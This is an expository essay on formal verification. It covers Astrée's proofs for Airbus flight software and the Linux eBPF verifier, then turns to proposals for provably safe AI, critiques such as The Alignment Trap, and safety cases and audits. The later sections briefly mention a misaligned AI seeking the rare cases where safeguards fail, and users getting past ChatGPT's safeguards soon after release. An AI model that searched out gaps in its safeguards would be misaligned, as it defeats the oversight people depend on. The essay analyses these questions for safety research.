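Ignoring the input terms, the next pass replaces s with 1.5s − 0.7t and t with s, which multiplies Q by exactly 0.7. Bounded inputs can increase Q, but once Q is large, the shrinking outweighs them. The pairs (s, t) for which Q stays below a constant fill an ellipse, so a large enough ellipse is inductive. Using a domain of such ellipses, Astrée proves that the output in the example stays between −1,327.05 and 1,327.05.

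Another domain links true-or-false variables to numbers. Blanchet and colleagues also used octagons, but applied them only to small groups of variables to save time. In the largest program, the analyser formed 2,600 groups averaging four variables each, and only 400 of these groups improved the result.

In November 2003, Astrée proved in 1 hour and 20 minutes that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, a program of 132,000 lines, had no run-time errors. The IEEE Control Systems Society reports that Astrée later analysed the A380's control code in 14 hours without a false alarm. Cousot (2007) puts the A380's primary flight-control software at a million lines.

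### Removing the last alarms

In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris, who were engineers at Airbus, describe the work from the user's side. They analysed a control program of about 200,000 lines, and each run took about six hours.

| Stage | Alarms |
|---|---|
| First analysis | 467 |
| After a new option made the analyser widen less often | 327 |
| After hints to analyse some cases separately | 11 |
| At the end | 0 |

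Astrée's developers had to add the option in the second row because no existing setting removed those alarms. The hints concerned a function that divides by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. The entries always differ by more than 1, but the analysis no longer tracked that the two positions were adjacent, so it allowed a difference of 0. Analysing each position separately restored this information, much as splitting the input region helps a neural network verifier.

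One of the last 11 alarms was genuine. The program tests two hardware inputs and then divides by their sum, but the inputs can change between the test and the division, so the sum can be 0.

A change to the program may undo this precision, and Delmas and Souyris warn that the analyser's supplier may then have to adapt the tool again. They also needed the developers' help with a data-formatting program that was at the edge of the family of programs Astrée was built for. Software whose tasks can interrupt one another is further outside that family. *INS*, a project description from the French research agency ANR, calls the same problem "much harder" for such software and describes a separate prototype for it.

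The proof also depends on information that Astrée cannot check. The user states the range of each input and the maximum number of clock ticks, which Delmas and Souyris set at 3,600,000, or ten hours at one tick every 10 milliseconds. They also replaced or removed some functions written in assembly language. A sensor value outside its stated range, or an error introduced by the compiler, could cause a fault that the proof does not cover. Astrée does check the hints, so they do not create this risk.

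Most importantly, a program with no run-time errors may still fly the aircraft incorrectly. For example, it can move a control surface the wrong way. Souyris and Delmas state in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that freedom from run-time errors is "obviously not a proof" that a program is safe. Airbus used other methods for other requirements, such as limits on execution time.

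### The Linux eBPF verifier

eBPF, the successor to the packet-filter language BPF, lets users run their own programs inside the Linux kernel, for example to route network traffic or monitor the system. An error there could damage the whole machine. Before loading a program, the kernel's verifier must therefore establish that the program accesses only permitted memory, uses values according to their types and halts. The developer supplies no proof, unlike with proof-carrying code.

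The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier simulates a program one path at a time. For each 64-bit register, it tracks the ranges of possible values and the bits whose values are known. The kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes a program that reads one byte and multiplies it by 14. The verifier records that the result lies between 0 and 3,570 and that its last bit is 0, because 14 is even. If the program then tests whether a value is greater than 8, the verifier sets the lower bound to 9 on the branch where the test succeeds and the upper bound to 8 on the other.

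Programmers have to include the checks that the verifier requires. For example, a program must check that a packet is at least 14 bytes long before reading its first 14 bytes. The verifier allows the read only on the branch where the check succeeds. It rejects a program without the check, even if every packet that arrives is long enough.

The verifier does not always find the most precise description its domains allow. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a value between 10 and 14 whose known bits allow only 8, 9, 12 and 13. The value must be 12 or 13, but the verifier compares only the outer bounds and the shared leading bits, and stops at the interval [10, 13]. Vishwanathan and colleagues know of no efficient method that always finds the most precise description for the five domains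 the verifier uses.

The Linux kernel's BPF verifier always halts because it explores at most a fixed number of instructions. The kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* gives this limit as one million. Early versions of the verifier rejected every program with a loop, but the kernel has allowed bounded loops since version 5.3. Each simulated pass through a loop counts towards the limit, and the verifier rejects any program whose analysis exceeds it.

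Branches multiply the paths, which quickly uses up the budget. Linux Plumbers Conference's *Making Sense of State Pruning* (2025) explains how the verifier avoids most of this work. The verifier saves its description of the registers and memory at selected instructions. If a later path reaches one of these instructions with a description that lies inside one saved there, the earlier approval covers it and the verifier can skip the rest of that path. For a six-instruction program with one branch, this reduces the number of simulated instructions from nine to six.

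### False rejections and wrong approvals

According to the kernel documentation, the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try to load it. The verifier rejects some safe programs, such as those whose only fault is that they contain unreachable instructions, which can do no harm. A developer can usually rewrite a small program, but false rejections can cause serious problems when they affect software already in use. Vishwanathan and colleagues cite an incident in which the verifier rejected valid networking programs after a reboot, which cut off an entire cluster of machines.

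Many false rejections have been traced to branches that can never run. Suppose a register's interval is [0, 15], its known bits show that it equals 15, and the program tests whether it is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the interval, so it explored the impossible branch and narrowed the interval to [0, 10]. Combining this with the known bits produced the invalid interval [15, 10]. The verifier then reset the register to "any value", continued along the branch, and could reject the program for a fault in code that never runs. Such problems led to bug reports for more than three years.

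Errors in the other direction are more dangerous, because a verifier whose bounds leave out a value the program can produce may approve an access to forbidden memory. Kernel developers have corrected such bounds several times, and *Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers* (2021) cites fixes for two kinds of bit shift. Until such an error is fixed, the verifier can let an unsafe program into the kernel even though its general method is sound.

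Vishwanathan and colleagues report that Agni, an automatic proof tool, has since verified the soundness of the verifier's individual arithmetic, logic and jump operations up to version 7.1-rc1 of the kernel. These proofs did not rule out the false rejections, because they cover only cases where at least one value fits all the descriptions of a register. On an impossible branch no value does, so the soundness condition holds trivially.

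To detect such branches, Vishwanathan and colleagues wrote a function that finds the next number above a given one that matches a set of known bits. Suppose the interval is [7, 9] and the known bits allow 4, 5, 12 and 13. Since 7 does not match and the next match, 12, lies outside the interval, no value fits both descriptions and the verifier can discard the branch. They used an automatic solver and the proof assistant Lean to prove that the function always returns the smallest match, and Linux has adopted the function. Their full check for impossible branches increased the computation required by 1.48% on average in their tests. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) applies another proof assistant, Rocq, to the multiplication of numbers with known and unknown bits.

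Undecidability does not prevent these proofs, because each operation acts on fixed-width numbers. The solver took only seconds for the new function. For whole programs, the verifier still relies on its budget and on rejecting programs it cannot verify.

### Conditions for success

Astrée and the eBPF verifier work under similar conditions, which trained neural networks meet only in part.

| Condition | Astrée | eBPF verifier | Trained networks |
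|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow, formal property | No run-time errors | Safe use of memory and types, termination | Available for robustness and simple output limits, but not for "does no harm" |
| Code that suits the checker | Generated C with a fixed structure | Bounded loops and explicit tests | Partly, through certified training and small architectures |
| A way to handle "unknown" | Engineers examine each alarm | The kernel rejects the program | Rejection or a fallback, if an acceptable one exists |

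Proving the absence of run-time errors, as Astrée does, would be of little use for a neural network. The code that evaluates a ReLU network consists mainly of additions and multiplications in fixed-length loops, so proving that it never divides by zero should be relatively easy. But the network's decisions depend on its weights, and a network that misclassifies every image can still run without a run-time error.

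Tailoring the analysis is also harder for trained networks. Blanchet and colleagues could design a domain for digital filters because control engineers know what a filter is for and why its output stays bounded. A single improvement often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms because the programs use the same components many times. The units of a trained network have no comparable specification. Certified training instead adapts the network's weights to the verifier, but this lowers accuracy.

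A verifier can always reject a network, but the developer may then have to retrain it, with no assurance that the next version will pass. A rejected eBPF program is easier to fix, because the programmer can add a missing check and load the program again.

This comparison rests on two successes, chosen because the tools are in use, and most of the accounts come from people who built or applied the tools. Neither case includes a control group of similar software without the verifier, so we don't know how many failures the verifiers prevented. The program that Blanchet and colleagues started with had already run for ten years without a run-time error. The cases show that useful checks before deployment are possible despite undecidability, but not how often such checks would succeed for other kinds of programs, let alone for trained models.

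Programs written by an AI system may meet the conditions better than the system itself does. The eBPF verifier applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the program, and it can reject any program it fails to prove safe. Its approval covers only memory, types and termination.

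## The guarantees asked of advanced AI before deployment

The eBPF verifier keeps programs it cannot prove safe out of the Linux kernel. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a similar rule for all powerful computer hardware to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks.

### Hardware that runs only proven code

Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, graphics processors and other powerful chips would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet an agreed specification. This extends proof-carrying code from one operating system to the whole industry. The same rule would apply to physical machines such as DNA synthesisers and drones, which would not operate without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AGI, because even a superintelligent system cannot do what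 is provably impossible.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has four steps: discover an algorithm, write a specification, write code that meets it, and prove that the code does so. AI would do most of the work, but people would keep control of the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect neural networks themselves to be proven to meet the specification. A network would discover the algorithm, and other tools would then extract it and rewrite it as ordinary code. This avoids verifying networks far larger than any in the verification competition. But it depends on extracting the algorithm, which they present as an aim of interpretability research and not as something researchers can already do.

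Undecidability does not block this plan, because the chip only has to check proofs, like the kernel in proof-carrying code. Tegmark and Omohundro point to an existing proof checker that is 300 lines long.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, since the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will split proofs into smaller parts. An 80-bit proof has 2^80 candidates (about 10^24), but two 40-bit halves searched separately have only about 2 trillion in total. This reduction depends on choosing a good intermediate statement to prove.

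Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if no proof exists that a system is safe, the system is unsafe. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it.

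If a fixed finite machine is safe, a proof of its safety exists, because a list of all its reachable states would be one. But the list may be too long for anyone to produce, so a system can be safe even though nobody will ever have a proof. Without a limit on memory, a system can be safe when no proof exists at all. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but has no proof from the chosen axioms. The completeness theorem then guarantees a structure that satisfies the axioms and contains a counterexample, but that counterexample is not an ordinary number. The earlier program that searches for a counterexample would run forever and never break its rule, even though the axioms could not prove this.

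### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches. Their seventeen authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, has three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
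- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a procedure that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

The verifier may check the AI system itself or only its outputs. If it checks only the outputs, the system can remain a black box. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate these effects. For example, it could represent a person by a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would have to establish safety for each of them.

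As in program analysis, the model must be precise enough, but need not be the most precise possible. If it includes every possible human response to an answer, almost every answer could lead to harm, and the verifier would approve almost nothing. Excluding unlikely behaviour lets the verifier approve more answers, but someone may then do what the model excludes.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow guarantees weaker than a proof that nothing unsafe can happen. They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means no quantitative guarantee.

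| Level | Method | What it can establish in a finite time |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Tests, from improvised checks to automated searches that also read the system's internal states | Any failures it happens to find |
| 6–7 | Searches that would cover every input if they ran forever | Any failures found so far |
| 8 | Searches with a known rate of coverage | How much remains unchecked |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be 0 | That the true probability is no higher |
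| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check | The same |

They regard only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Verification at levels 6 and 7 may never confirm that a system is safe, just as a search for a crash in an arbitrary program may never confirm that there is none. At level 9, a verifier can always give a sound answer despite undecidability, because "the probability of failure is at most 1" is true of every system, though this answer is as useless as "unknown". The theorems rule out only a verifier that always finds the tightest bound.

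One example is a language model that translates programs from C to Rust and proves that each translation does the same thing as the original. No algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. But the translator needs only one proof for each program it delivers, and if it cannot find one, it can try a different translation.

### The programmes in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple led. ARIA has cancelled Technical Area 2, the part meant to develop a general-purpose workflow for safeguarding AI, in what ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* calls a "strategic pivot". In a November interview with ARIA (2025), the programme's director described the remaining part as a toolkit for mathematical assurance in a wider range of areas, including software and hardware verification.

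The new plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, combines tools for writing and reviewing formal models with applications such as software verification and hardware security. ARIA expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, where engineers can already state many requirements formally. ARIA now lists Dalrymple as a technical adviser.

In an interview with the *Guardian*, Dalrymple warned against assuming that advanced AI systems are reliable. Jamaica Gleaner (2026) quotes him as saying that the necessary science is "just not likely to materialise in time, given the economic pressure", which is a concern about time rather than computability. According to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), he thinks the most realistic course is technical work to control and mitigate the risks.

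Daigle (2026) reports in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* that DARPA, the US defence research agency, has invited proposals for combining machine learning with automated reasoning, so that proofs can support claims about the resulting systems. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model of their environment and build a symbolic abstraction of it for a verifier to analyse. The paper is a research agenda, though it cites earlier work on learning world models with measurable abstraction error.

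### Whether a model can cover the physical world

Critics object that a proof applies to a system of symbols, whereas a drone or a human body is physical. Biology has no complete set of rules for deriving what a new virus will do. Even with perfect rules, a prediction would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that physics alone is not enough, since whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes AI researcher Ben Goertzel's concern that a revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant.

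Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty. An AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself show that accurate models are possible. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model makes explicit.

The reply about dangerous plans is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might follow from every output the verifier approves. The reply about assumptions is correct, but the stated assumptions may still be false.

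Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate how uncertainty affects a guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With an error rate of one in a million per step, the chance of avoiding any error is 99% over 10,000 steps but only 37% over a million. Keeping it at 99% over a million steps requires an error rate of about one in 100 million. The proof cannot establish this error rate, so someone has to justify it with data or expert judgement. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) adds that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

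Critics argue that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating entire human bodies. This objection applies in full to the AI system that Dalrymple and colleagues imagine, which would verify whether a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below some bound. Another of the proposals is only that a synthesiser should never make certain known pathogens. If this means never producing a sequence on a fixed list, a simple comparison with the list is enough.

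A valid proof about a machine applies to its design, and a buyer cannot easily tell whether the physical machine matches that design. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys. These sensors would help only against the kinds of tampering that the designers had modelled.

### Keeping a label and never causing harm

The table compares a requirement that existing verifiers can sometimes prove with one that people often want from advanced AI.

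| | "This network keeps its label within this input region" | "This model never causes harm" |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every image within 2/255 of one photograph | Every conversation and task |
| Bad outcome | Another class gets a higher score | No complete formal definition exists |
| World model | None needed | Must cover everyone and everything the outputs affect |
| Time | One pass through the network | All later effects |
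| Decidable? | Yes, and co-NP-complete for ReLU networks | The question has no status until someone states it formally |

The claim about the label concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, so it holds regardless of the rest of the world. A verifier may run out of time, but it is clear what the verifier has to prove.

The claim about harm is not yet a mathematical question, so it is neither decidable nor undecidable. Different ways of making it precise lead to different problems:

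- **The model never outputs a string on a given list.** A filter can guarantee this, however complicated the model is.
- **The model never outputs a program that can crash.** No algorithm can decide this for every program, but the system could release only programs that come with a proof.
- **No answer ever leaves anyone worse off.** This needs a definition of "worse off" and a model of what would have happened without the answer.

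Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Prohibiting only advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. A simpler substitute for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail when a capable system optimises for it.

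Advocates of formal guarantees reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. A whole system can also be easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can fully define what it means for a car's camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but engineers can require the car to keep a certain distance from people. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as preventing anyone from logging in to a computer without valid credentials.

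Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, uses information theory to argue that no specification of an ambiguous concept such as harm can be complete. If an action is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, determining which it is requires one bit of information. A rule that is right 90% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions, supplies about 0.53 bits. Young argues that some shortfall always remains. But the general inequality behind the argument allows the shortfall to be zero, so the conclusion depends on assuming that no specification can settle every case.

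An incomplete specification can still be safe if its only errors are to forbid harmless actions. A rule that forbids every harmful action and some harmless ones over-approximates harm. But to show that the rule forbids every harmful action, people must agree enough about what counts as harm to conclude that the actions it permits are harmless.

Young proposes physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that hold whatever its software does, much as a circuit breaker trips when the current is too high. These limits are easy to specify, but they would not stop a chatbot from giving bad advice.

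### The Alignment Trap

Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about particular systems, though some writers conclude directly from it that nobody can prove an advanced AI system safe before deployment. *On Controllability of AI* goes further and claims that even if someone could build a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. It quotes an opinion that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible, although a counter that stops a system after 1,000 words provably limits the length of its answers, however complex the system is.

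The preprint *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) combines objections about computational complexity, computability and specification. More capable AI can do more damage, so society demands a lower error rate from it. Yao argues that verifying such low rates becomes intractable when it matters most.

The main theorem concerns the computational difficulty of verifying that a system is safe. Its proof converts a logical formula with m variables into a system that causes a catastrophe on exactly those inputs that make the formula false. The system is therefore safe exactly when the formula is always true, and deciding whether a formula is always true is co-NP-complete. A single bad input among the 2^m possible inputs gives an error rate of 2^−m, so the proof also covers any permitted error rate below that.

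This hard region shrinks as systems become more complex. With m = 30 input bits, 2^−m is already slightly below one in a billion, and with 100 it is about 8 × 10^−31. The proof therefore does not cover a tolerance of one in a billion for larger systems, although Yao claims that such practical tolerances fall in the hard region for any sufficiently complex system.

Testing can also establish failure rates that are not too small. If three million inputs, drawn at random from the same distribution as those the system will receive in use, produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. Yao answers that a misaligned AI would seek out the rare cases where safeguards fail, so only the worst case matters. This is a serious objection to random testing, but the co-NP result does not prove it.

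Yao also claims that robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero among all possible networks, meaning that randomly chosen weights would almost certainly not produce one. A simple network is a counterexample. Suppose its output is w·ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 1, and it is safe if the output never exceeds 1. Every weight w up to 1 is safe, and any weight below 1 remains safe under small changes. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold, whereas almost certainly none would have if the safe set had measure zero.

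The undecidability theorem states that for any system that can cause a catastrophe and any safeguard that prevents it, verifying that the safeguard works is undecidable. But once the system and safeguard are fixed, verification is a single yes-or-no question, which is always decidable, and the theorem already assumes that the answer is yes. The undecidability theorem also cannot apply to the systems in the main theorem, because verifying those is co-NP-complete and therefore decidable.

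The specification argument is sounder. If a system must avoid every outcome that anyone considers catastrophic, it may have no permitted outputs. For instance, one group might consider it catastrophic for a chatbot to give medical advice in an emergency, while another might consider it catastrophic to refuse, and verification cannot resolve that disagreement.

Yao sees three options: limit AI systems to what people can verify, accept risks that nobody can rule out, or develop systems that are safe by construction. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace networks with proven code is close to the third option. Current practice is closest to the second, combined with tests and monitoring.

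### Safety cases, system cards and audits

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before training runs for frontier models, the most capable ones. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Dalrymple and colleagues also want developers to make a positive case for safety, with quantified guarantees. They accept theoretical or empirical arguments for it. A safety case can therefore include a formal proof but does not have to.

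A safety case written before training cannot contain a proof about the trained model, because the model's weights do not exist yet. It could contain a proof about the training environment, for example that the isolation software gives the model no route to the internet. That proof would still depend on a correct description of the hardware and the computer network.

System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, mainly describe tests and the developer's conclusions from them. The tests include red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Like any testing, red-teaming can miss failures. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

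Under audit laws such as Illinois SB 315, an outside party examines a developer's safety work. An auditor can check whether the developer followed its procedures and reported its results accurately, but these checks do not establish how the model behaves on untested inputs. Audits, safety cases and system cards all rely on tests, records and expert judgement, and do not require a formal proof that the model is safe.

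Such evidence can support a numerical limit on risk, but only a modest one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. A car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is lower would take about three million miles without a failure. The result would also apply only while conditions stayed the same, and they might change if, for example, other drivers started to behave more aggressively around such cars.

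Combining safeguards can reduce the amount of testing needed. If two filters each miss one dangerous request in 1,000, and their errors are independent, together they miss one in a million. But two filters trained on similar data may miss the same requests, and in the worst case the second filter adds nothing. A safety case that relies on the one-in-a-million figure therefore needs evidence that the errors are independent.

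A law requiring a formal proof of a frontier model's general behaviour would currently amount to a ban. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current methods cannot provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. It still recommends formal verification for code that AI systems write, for the software around a model and for containment measures. Regulators could require proofs for these while accepting tests for the model itself.
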